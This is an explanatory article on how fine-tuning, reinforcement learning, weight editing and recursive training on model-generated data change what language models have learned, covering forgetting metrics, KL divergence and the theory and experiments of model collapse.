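# How Well Learned Properties of AI Models Survive Repeated Fine-Tuning and Weight Editing

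## What can change when a trained model is trained or edited again

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. Its arithmetic, its knowledge of capital cities and its tendency to decline dangerous requests all depend on the same weights, so a developer who adjusts the weights to improve one can disturb another.

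Developers often fine-tune existing models for new tasks, train models on text that earlier models wrote, and rewrite single facts directly in the weights. Researchers study how much of what a model had already learned remains after these changes, particularly when several are made in a row.

### The stages of training

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes the whole training process for a family of open models, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights. That model gained most of its knowledge in pretraining, when the team trained an untrained network to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Midtraining continued this on another 1.9 trillion or so tokens, chosen more carefully and with more reasoning, coding and instruction following.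 During this stage, the team also extended the length of text the model could handle at once to 512,000 tokens. Post-training then made the model a better assistant. The team trained five copies, each on its own domain such as search or tool use, merged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned the result on demonstrations to fix gaps found in testing.

Other developers divide training differently. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, followed by a separate stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens for long documents. The K2 Team counts that kind of stage as part of midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than pretraining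 and larger than post-training. However the stages are divided, the trained model that a user downloads has already been through a long series of changes to its weights.

### Three ways to change a trained model

Fine-tuning is further training on new data or a new reward. At each step, the training program computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with the learning rate controlling the size of the change.

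Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Its loss is the average of $-\log \pi(o \mid q)$, where $\pi(o \mid q)$ is the probability the model gives to the example answer $o$ for question $q$. An answer with probability 0.1 contributes 2.3 to the loss, and one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, so training raises the probability of the example answers. The loss contains no term for questions outside the dataset, so any change in the model's answers to them is a side effect.

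Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) describe a common version, GRPO, in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. For each question, the current model writes a group of answers, a checker scores them, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group average. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.75 and the other three get −0.25. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how strongly one round can favour any single change. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. Data sampled from the current version of the model is called on-policy data, and it changes as the model changes, even if the questions stay the same. Many developers also use direct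 preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

SFT and RL can each update every weight or only a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank (the inner dimension of the product $BA$) of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in RL even at rank 1, and in SFT until the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. Freezing $W$ does not protect what the model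 knew, because the model computes with the sum of $W$ and $BA$, and its outputs can still change a lot. But because $W$ itself stays the same, removing $BA$ restores the original model.

Developers can use the same procedures to train a model, or its successor, on text the model generated. This is common practice. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* were synthetic. The risk comes from repeating the process, because each model then learns from text that reflects the previous model's omissions. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy or variety model collapse, though they do not agree on a definition.

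A weight edit is meant to be more precise than fine-tuning. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that places Watts Humphrey at the Illinois Institute of Technology, where the editor wants the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The leading family of methods, locate-then-edit, first looks for the token and the layer whose internal activity most strongly determines the answer. The token is often the last one in the subject's name. The method then calculates a change to one set of weights in that region that produces the new answer while disturbing a sample of other facts as little as possible. Sequential editing, which applies edits one after another without resetting the model, is much closer to real use than a single edit to a fresh copy.

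### Four kinds of learned property

A learned property is anything a model acquired in training that someone can measure. Four kinds matter here, and they call for different tests.

An ability is something the model can do, such as solving school mathematics problems or writing working code. Researchers usually measure how an ability changes by comparing the model's accuracy on a fixed set of problems before and after the further training or editing.

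Testing an edited fact takes more than one question. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, use four tests. Reliability is whether the model gives the new answer to the original question, and generalization is whether it does so when the question is reworded. Locality is whether unrelated answers stay the same. For example, the model should still say that a colleague of Humphrey's works in Illinois. Portability is whether the model also gives the answers that follow from the new fact, such as placing Humphrey's employer in Massachusetts. Many editing studies leave portability out, but a model can pass the other three tests after learning little more than a new string of words.

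A behaviour is what a model does by default, such as refusing, hedging or writing at length. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separates this from what the model can do when prompted ideally, and from how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a required format. It measures refusals as a rate over harmful and harmless requests, and reports each score relative to the model before the change. Of its 52 metrics, 14 rely on another language model as judge. Across ten judges, the relative scores differed by about one percentage point on average, which is small compared with the changes the researchers were looking for.

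The fourth kind is the output distribution, meaning the answers a model might give and how often it would give each. One sampled answer per question gives little information about this distribution, so researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. This equals $1-(1-m)^k$ if each answer is right with probability $m$. Suppose $m$ falls from 2% to 0.2% on a hard problem. Pass@1 drops by less than two percentage points, which would barely change a benchmark average, but pass@64 drops from 73% to 12%.

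### What an average score can hide

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated tasks. On those tasks, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so mean accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. Cho et al. propose reporting retention, the share of initially correct answers that remain correct.

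Not every flip is a lost ability, though. On multiple-choice tests some of the early correct answers were lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates the share of right-to-wrong flips due to luck, for questions with $k$ options, as

$$\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, that comes to 3% of all items, about the size of the losses that Cho and colleagues counted. The formula assumes that guesses before and after are independent, and a lightly fine-tuned model probably repeats most of its old guesses, so 3% is likely too high for such a case. Still, a raw count of flips overstates forgetting to some degree.

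Gains and later losses on the same question can also cancel out. Shen and colleagues split the net gain on each question into attained gain (the best success rate so far minus the starting rate) and unrecovered loss (the best rate minus the current one). If the success rate rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50%, the net gain is 30 points, which is an attained gain of 60 minus an unrecovered loss of 30.

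The loss may also be in an ability that the standard tests do not measure. In the study by Thede and colleagues, one model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following after training on legal data, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

Right-or-wrong scoring can also mislead when applied to edited models, because the answer key may not match what the model said before the edit. Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 2,000 questions from a popular editing benchmark. Its answers agreed in substance with the key on only about a third of them. Even on that third, strict matching of the wording gave a score of 0.5%. A metric that gives an unedited model such a low score cannot show what an edit did to it, and Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output probabilities before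 and after the edit instead.

### KL divergence and the cost of a small step

The standard tool for that comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an old distribution $P$ and a new one $Q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the original and fine-tuned distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, suppose a model asked to name a pet answers "dog" 90% of the time and "cat" 10%. If fine-tuning moves it to an even split, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.37$ with natural logarithms. If fine-tuning instead moves it to 99.9% "dog", the divergence is again about 0.37, although "dog" was already the favourite answer. This divergence comes from "cat" becoming a hundred times rarer.

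The order of the two distributions matters. With the new one first, the divergence is 0.51 for the even split but only 0.10 for the near-disappearance of "cat", because the calculation weights each answer by how often the new model gives it, and in the second case that model rarely outputs "cat".

The inputs used to measure KL divergence also matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that the KL penalty in common RL methods puts the new model first and uses inputs from the new task. They argue that tracking forgetting requires putting the old model first and using inputs from the old tasks. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most $B\sqrt{HD/2}$, where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens and $D$ the mean KL per token. For answers of up to 100 tokens, rewards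 between 0 and 1 and a $D$ of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.07. With 1,000 tokens and a $D$ of 0.001, it is about 0.71, which rules out very little.

KL describes outputs, while training and editing change weights. Fisher information connects the two. Write $d$ for the change in the weights. At $d=0$ the divergence is zero, and since it can never be negative, this is a minimum and the slope there is zero too. The first thing that can make it grow is curvature. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives that curvature by differentiating the KL twice with respect to the new weights, and the result is the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $gg^{\mathsf T}$ where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of an output that the model itself might produce. For small changes, then,

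$$\mathrm{KL}\approx \tfrac12\, d^{\mathsf T} F d$$

In a model with two weights and $F=\mathrm{diag}(100,\,1)$, a step of 0.1 along the first weight disturbs the outputs by $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01=0.5$. The same step along the second disturbs them by 0.005, a hundredth as much. Real networks seem to be similarly lopsided, with a few sharp directions and many nearly flat ones, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The size of a weight change and the number of weights it touches are therefore both poor guides to its effect.

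$F$ is too large to write down in full for a large model. With 379 billion weights, it would have more than $10^{23}$ entries. Like others before them, Luo and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which gives one sensitivity per weight but ignores how weights act in combination.

The approximation is also accurate only for small changes, because it drops terms that grow with the cube of the step, and these dominate when the change is large. It can then err in either direction. Suppose the model in the pet example has a single weight, equal to the probability of "dog", so that $F=1/(0.9\times0.1)\approx11.1$. For a move from 90% to 89%, the formula gives 0.00056, close to the true value of 0.00052. For a move from 90% to 50%, it gives 0.89, more than double the true 0.37. For a move from 90% to 99.9%, where the rarer answer nearly disappears, it gives 0.05, about a seventh of the true value.

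### Three sources of instability

Sampling error arises whenever a model is trained on a finite set of model outputs. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand samples, in which case a model trained only on those samples has no examples of it to learn from. Larger samples and new data from other sources reduce the problem.

Updates interfere with each other when a change meant for one input alters the outputs for another, because both pass through the same weights. This interference does not depend on sample size and can happen at the first update, even with perfect data. It is worst when training on the new task changes the weights in directions that strongly affect the old outputs.

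Accumulated drift is the sum of many changes, each tolerable alone. It builds up faster when the steps point the same way. Along the flat direction of the two-weight model, one step of 0.1 does 0.005 of damage. Ten such steps with random signs do about 0.05 on average, while ten in the same direction do 0.5, a hundred times as much as one step. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it would measure 0.005 every time.

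## Why models trained on their own outputs lose rare cases

Sampling error is easiest to study in a loop where each model learns only from the outputs of the model before it. The replacement loop works like this:

1. Fit a model to $n$ examples.
2. Sample $n$ new examples from the fitted model.
3. Discard the old examples.
4. Fit a fresh model to the new examples and return to step 2.

With a perfect fit and infinite $n$, the loop would never change the distribution, but with finite samples every pass alters it a little. Step 3 throws away the originals, so later passes lack the information to correct the error. Developers rarely discard everything, so this is a worst case, but much of the theory of model collapse starts from it.

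### Where the errors come from

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error. It treats sampling error, which comes from finite samples, as the main one.

The second is limited expressiveness, meaning that the model is too simple for the data. A single bell curve cannot fit data with two peaks, however many examples there are. On its own, this error occurs only in the first round, because later rounds train on data generated from a single bell curve. The third is imperfect training, in which the optimisation procedure or the choice of loss can lead to a poor fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

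The way developers generate text can add another error. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that common decoding methods favour the most probable sequences instead of sampling faithfully from the model. If the developer always takes the most likely answer from the pet-naming model that prefers "dog", the next training set contains only dogs, and a larger sample does not help. Shabgahi and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights gave noticeably higher probabilities to its own text than to unseen text, while the model they started from showed no such gap.

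Selecting outputs can have a similar effect. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model that generates its own training problems and solutions succeeds repeatedly on easy cases but often produces nothing usable on hard ones, so hard cases become scarcer in its training data.

### A rare word

A model that only counts words gives each word a probability equal to its share of the training data. If the next model trains on 1,000 words sampled from this one, a one-in-a-thousand word has a 37% chance of not appearing, since $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. If the word doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero and never produces it, and neither does any later model.

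About 26% of the time, the word instead appears twice or more, and the next model then overproduces it. Gains and losses balance exactly, so the word's probability averaged over many runs stays at 0.001. In any single run, though, the probability drifts until it reaches zero or one, where it stays. As Shumailov and colleagues note, a word's chance of ending up as the only one left equals its original probability. About 999 runs in 1,000 therefore lose this word, and in the remaining run the model ends up producing only this word.

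Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long the loss takes. In a large corpus, each occurrence of a rare word leads on average to one occurrence in the next round, and to none with probability $1/e$. Let $h_k$ be the chance that a single occurrence still has descendants after $k$ rounds. Then

$$h_0=1,\qquad h_k=1-e^{-h_{k-1}}$$

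and $h_k$ eventually falls roughly as $2/k$. A word that occurs $c$ times in the original data disappears only when all $c$ lines of descent have died out, so its chance of survival is $1-(1-h_k)^c$.

| Occurrences in the original data | Survival after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

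The number of rounds a word is expected to survive therefore depends on how often it occurred in the original text. Suresh and colleagues tested this on models that count short word sequences, starting from Wikipedia text and generating a million tokens per round. Their formulas, derived for single words, also closely matched the number of longer sequences that survived.

Unlike a model that only counts words, a neural language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so it can still produce a word missing from its latest training data. The calculation shows how quickly the data lose information about rare words, but the network may lose it more slowly.

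### A bell curve that narrows and drifts

For numerical data, the standard simple example is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The model fits the samples by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make them most probable. These are the sample mean $\bar{x}$ and the average squared distance of the samples from $\bar{x}$.

This estimate of the variance is slightly too small. Because $\bar{x}$ comes from the samples themselves, it fits them better than the true mean does:

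$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

On average, the first term on the right is $n\sigma^2$ and the second is $\sigma^2$, which leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n$ gives an expected variance of $(1-1/n)\,\sigma^2$. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance is multiplied by 0.99 each round, so after 100 rounds it is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ of the original.

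Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant, but the model still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and multiplying many such factors together typically gives a result below one. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by one of 0.5 gives 0.75. With 100 samples, this effect alone lowers the typical variance by about 1% per round, while the average stays constant because the variance grows in a few runs.

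Under maximum likelihood the two effects combine, and the typical run keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds, compared with an average of 37%. Suresh and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability one under either estimator.

The mean wanders for a simpler reason. The sample mean misses the true mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, a tenth of a standard deviation when $n$ is 100. The next model centres its samples on the wrong value, misses that value in turn, and has no original data to pull it back. The errors add up like the steps of a random walk, although the steps shrink as the distribution narrows. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared drift after $k$ rounds is

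$$\sigma^2\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^k\right]$$

After 100 rounds of 100 samples, the mean drifts by about 0.8 original standard deviations. The distribution eventually narrows to a spike whose position depends on chance. In all 25 runs that Suresh and colleagues simulated, the standard deviation went to zero, and the means settled at different values.

Larger samples slow this down. Since $(1-1/n)^n$ is close to 0.37 for any large $n$, a loop with a million samples per round needs about a million rounds to lose as much variance as the small loop lost in 100. Variance falls far faster when the developer deliberately narrows the distribution to avoid odd outputs. If each round samples from a distribution with 90% of the fitted variance, about 35% of the variance is left after ten rounds, however large the samples are.

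### Early loss, late loss and the discarded data

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the tails of the distribution, which are its improbable cases. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. The toy cases show that early collapse can come long before late collapse. With 1,000 samples per round, a one-in-a-thousand word has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, while a Gaussian takes about 1,000 rounds to lose most of its variance. Early collapse is therefore the realistic concern for a developer who repeats the loop only a few times. It is also harder to detect, because rare cases barely affect the score on a test that weights cases by how common they are.

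Both derivations depend on discarding the earlier data. If the developer kept the original 1,000 words, a word that occurred once among them would stay in the training set, and every later counting model would give it some probability.

The theory in the 2024 paper makes the same assumption. Its general formula allows each training set to mix outputs from the new model, data from the previous round and original data, but the proofs set the last two shares to zero. The published text misprinted this condition by setting the new model's share to zero, which would have left no feedback loop to analyse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fixed the error in an *Author Correction* (2025). The proofs by Suresh and colleagues also cover only the replacement loop, so none of these results shows that collapse is inevitable when developers keep or add real data.

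### The first experiments

For their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, about 1/3,000 the size of the largest *K2-Horizon* model. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset, and they repeated the process for up to nine generations. They ran each experiment five times.

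The results are given in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered the perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 115 to 34. Later generations trained for five passes over purely generated text performed worse, losing "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". With ten passes and a random 10% of the original data mixed in each time, the degradation was minor.

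More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as the toy cases would suggest. But there was also a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers penalised repetition to test whether repetition was the cause, perplexity doubled.

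The team generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so favours common text. Some of the loss therefore probably came from beam search rather than sampling error. The experiment still shows that a small language model can deteriorate within a few generations, much sooner than the Gaussian calculation suggests for a large sample.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the sampling bias in image models. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing it in many small steps. In the replacement loop, they trained each new model from scratch on as many synthetic images as there had been real ones.

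The team measured quality as precision, roughly the share of synthetic images that lie close to real ones, and variety as recall, the share of real images that lie close to synthetic ones. With unbiased sampling, both fell over five generations. Faint cross-hatched marks on the synthetic faces grew stronger with each generation. By the tenth generation, the synthetic digits were illegible. The clusters for the ten digits had begun to merge and had drifted away from the real ones, much as the mean drifts in the Gaussian case.

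When sampling was biased towards typical images, precision rose but recall fell even faster. The digits stayed legible, but the model eventually produced only slight variations on one version of each digit. A developer who checked only the quality of individual images would have thought the training was successful.

Alemohammad and colleagues also ran loops that included real data. Keeping the original images only slowed the decline, but adding enough new real images in each generation prevented it.

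### Lost detail and copied images in diffusion models

More recent work suggests that shrinking variance poorly describes what happens in diffusion models. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) showed in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that these models can drift even with unlimited data and perfect training. In practice, developers stop denoising slightly early because the calculation becomes unstable near the end. Every output therefore keeps a small amount of Gaussian noise, which the next model learns as part of the data.

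If stopping early leaves noise equivalent to a time $t_0$ in the noising process, then $k$ rounds without fresh data have the same effect as running the noising process once for a time $kt_0$. For example, if $t_0$ is 0.01 and the data have two equal peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the peaks merge after 156 rounds. Fine structure disappears sooner than coarse structure. With the same $t_0$, after 100 rounds the mean has shrunk to 61% of its original value, while a feature that takes a tenth-degree polynomial to describe has shrunk to 0.7%.

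The end state here is a standard Gaussian, which is broad noise, whereas sampling error alone would have led to a spike. The variance can even grow along the way. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the drift still occurs when a fixed share of every training set is fresh real data, but it then ends at a blurred version of the data instead of pure noise. Developers can remove the accumulated error by stopping later in each successive round, if the other errors are negligible.

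In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a different change, in which models shift from generating new images to copying their training images. They ran the replacement loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with starting sets of 1,024 to 32,768 images. They measured the distance from each generated image to the nearest image in that model's training set, and the average distance fell almost exponentially from round to round. Models that started from the largest set produced novel images at first and near-copies several rounds later. With 1,024 images, copying began in the first round.

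Shi and colleagues attribute the change to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out the images are. A shrinking dataset cannot explain it, because the number of training images stayed the same throughout each run. In their plots, the synthetic images gather into many tight clusters while total variance hardly changes, so variance does not capture most of the loss. Across dataset sizes and rounds, the entropy of a training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance score, while the correlation with variance was much weaker.

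That 0.91 may partly reflect how the researchers defined the two measures, since the entropy estimate uses distances between neighbouring training images and the copying score uses distances from generated images to training images. A direct intervention provides better evidence. The team generated twice as many images as they needed and kept a subset that were far apart from one another. Later models copied less, even in the replacement loop, where no real images were available to select. It remains unexplained why entropy falls, but sampling error, training error and the model's biases could all contribute.

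### Forecasting the loss of a rare category

These studies show that rare cases tend to disappear, but they do not give a developer the odds that a particular one will. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, estimate those odds without running the full training loop hundreds of times at every setting. Each training set in their loop has 128 examples, of which a fixed number are fresh real data and the rest come from the previous model. This is milder than training each model only on the previous model's outputs.

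The user first chooses a rare category and a core of its most typical members. A run fails if, after six rounds, the model produces the core at less than half its original rate. The forecast separates two sources of chance. The first is the number of rare examples in the next training set, whose probabilities can be calculated from the current model's output rates. The second is how a model responds to a training set with a given number of rare examples. This has to be measured experimentally, so the researchers train many separate models for one generation each, using a few short pilot loops to build realistic training sets. Applying the two parts in turn six times gives the probability of failure.

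Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running the full loops that tested them. On two-dimensional data, the forecast failure rates for nine of ten kinds of model were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. The forecasts for the tenth, a standard version of a diffusion sampler called DDIM, were off by 16.4 points. Its outputs became steadily stranger each round, which breaks the forecasting method's assumption that a model responds to similar training sets in much the same way in every round. Stopping the sampler earlier cut the error to 4.9 points.

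The researchers also tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with T-shirts as the common category and bags making up 20%. Each training set contained 72 real images and 56 synthetic ones. In one version, they added noise to the compressed codes behind the synthetic images before decoding them for the next round, which raised the observed failure rate from 8.9% to 35.4%. The method forecast 10.9% without the noise and 34.6% with it. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each model reproduces the proportions in its training data, gave 3.7% and 21.0%.

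In the noisy version, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, so counting category labels would not have revealed any loss. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the added noise. The noise had made the real bag shapes less distinct and turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier mistook for bags.

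The method currently requires the user to name the rare category in advance, so it cannot find one that nobody thought to check. The single-generation experiments must also include the same kind of noise as the real loop. When the researchers reused experiments from the noise-free version, they predicted a failure rate of 8.8%, but the true rate was 35.4%. All the tests used training sets of 128 examples, so it is unclear how well such forecasts would work for a large language model.

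## When recursive training stays stable

The replacement loop is unusually harsh because each model trains only on the previous model's output. Most developers keep the data they already have and add to it, and some of what they add is new material from people. Two milder loops are closer to this practice. In one, the accumulating loop, each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated. The other also includes some new real examples in every batch.

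Estimating an average shows how much this matters. Suppose each batch has 100 samples with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of one batch has an expected squared error of 0.01. In the replacement loop, each round adds another 0.01, which makes 1.0 after 100 rounds. In the accumulating loop, the batch added in round $t$ is only one part in $t$ of the pool. It moves the pooled average by $1/t$ of its own sampling error and so adds $0.01/t^2$ to the squared error. However many rounds there are, the total stays below

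$$0.01\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\cdots\right)=0.01\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx0.016$$

| Training data | Expected squared error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Replace the old data each round | 1.0 |
| Accumulate, with no fresh real data | 0.016 |
| Accumulate, with new batches 90% synthetic | 0.008 |
| Accumulate, with new batches 50% synthetic | 0.0006 |
| Accumulate real data only | 0.0001 |

The spread of the samples is held fixed in these figures, so they show only how the average drifts. Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but only fresh real data can reduce it below the first batch's 0.01.

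### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued for accumulating data soon after the first reports of collapse. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data were therefore also synthetic, but they served as the fixed original that later models had to match. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch. Loss on test stories rose from round to round for every model they tried when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

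Accumulation also gives later models more data and more training steps, which could explain the difference. To check this, the team grew a purely synthetic dataset at the same pace. The loss still rose, though more slowly. In linear models, the error in this case grows like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$, which has no upper limit, so both the original data and the size of the dataset matter.

The results for images were more mixed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, on photographs of faces. Test error kept rising under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender. But glasses and accessories disappeared even though the original photographs were in every training set, so keeping the old data evidently does not guarantee that a model will reproduce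 the rarer details in it.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the theory to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard assumptions, a model repeatedly retrained on the original data plus all earlier models' outputs stays accurate even as the original data become a negligible share of the pool, provided the sample size grows slightly with the number of rounds. They also constructed artificial cases where a model would learn correctly from enough real data but collapses arbitrarily fast once its own outputs are added to the training data.

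### How much fresh real data is enough

A developer collecting new data from the web usually can't tell which examples are real. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out what happens in this situation when the data are Gaussian. The loop works like this:

1. Fit a mean and covariance to an initial set of real samples. (The covariance records the variance in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.)
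2. Draw a new batch. Each sample comes from the fitted model with probability $s_t$ and from the real distribution otherwise.
3. Add the batch to the pool, refit to the whole pool without distinguishing real from synthetic, and return to step 2.

Let $w_t$ be the new batch's share of the enlarged pool. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the fitted distribution converges to the true one if, and only if,

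$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-s_t)\,w_t=\infty$$

The reason is easiest to see for the mean. Let $e_t$ be its current error. The real samples in the next batch centre on the true mean and the synthetic ones on the fitted mean, so the batch as a whole is off by $s_te_t$ on average. After mixing the batch into the pool, the error is

$$e_{t+1}=(1-w_t)\,e_t+w_ts_te_t+\text{noise}=\left[1-(1-s_t)\,w_t\right]e_t+\text{noise}$$

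Each round thus removes a fraction $(1-s_t)w_t$ of the existing error. The factor $1-s_t$ is the real share of the batch, since only real samples pull the estimate towards the truth. The factor $w_t$ appears because a batch can move the pool only in proportion to its size. If these fractions have an infinite sum, the early error shrinks to zero, along with the noise that later batches add, but if the sum is finite, some of the early error remains forever.

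When all batches are the same size, $w_t$ falls roughly as $1/t$. Any fixed positive fraction of the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so a constant 1% share of real data is enough in the long run. The real share can also fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of $1/\ln(t+2)$ satisfies the condition (14% after 1,000 rounds and 7% after a million), but a share of $1/\sqrt t$ falls too fast (3% after 1,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million).

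Batch size can affect whether training stays stable. If every batch doubles the pool, $w_t$ is always one half and even a real share of $1/t$ is enough, though that share would be too small with equal batches.

With no fresh real data, the sum is zero and the model neither converges nor diverges. The expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its value after the first round, which uses only real data. In a simulation that began with 20 real samples and added 10 synthetic ones per round, this error rose by 74% and then levelled off.

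### Why a synthetic majority slows learning

The criterion concerns infinitely many rounds, and no developer has that long. Turgeman and Tirer therefore also derived how fast the squared error of the mean falls as the pool size $N$ grows, for equal batches with a constant synthetic share $s$:

$$\text{squared error}\;\propto\;\begin{cases}1/N & s<\tfrac12\\[2pt] (\ln N)/N & s=\tfrac12\\[2pt] 1/N^{\,2(1-s)} & s>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

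Sampling noise falls at the usual rate of $1/N$ as the number of samples $N$ grows. Errors from early rounds, which re-enter training through the model's own outputs, fade as $1/N^{2(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the synthetic fraction of the data. Below 50% synthetic data, these errors fade faster than the noise, so the total error still falls as $1/N$, although it is larger by a constant factor. Above 50%, they fade more slowly than the noise and determine the overall rate.

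| Synthetic share of new data | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about $10^{15}$ times |
| 100% | impossible |

At a 99% synthetic share, convergence is mathematically guaranteed but has no practical use. The error can also rise before it falls. In the simulation with 20 initial samples, it first rose by 25% at a 90% synthetic share and by 62% at 99%. The proof of these rates covers only the mean, but the covariance behaved the same way in simulations.

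The rates also show when detecting synthetic data would be worthwhile. If less than half the data is synthetic, a perfect detector that discarded every generated sample would increase the effective amount of data, measured in independent real samples, by at most a constant factor. In a pool of a million samples that is 90% to 95% synthetic, the same detector would increase it by a factor of about 1,000.

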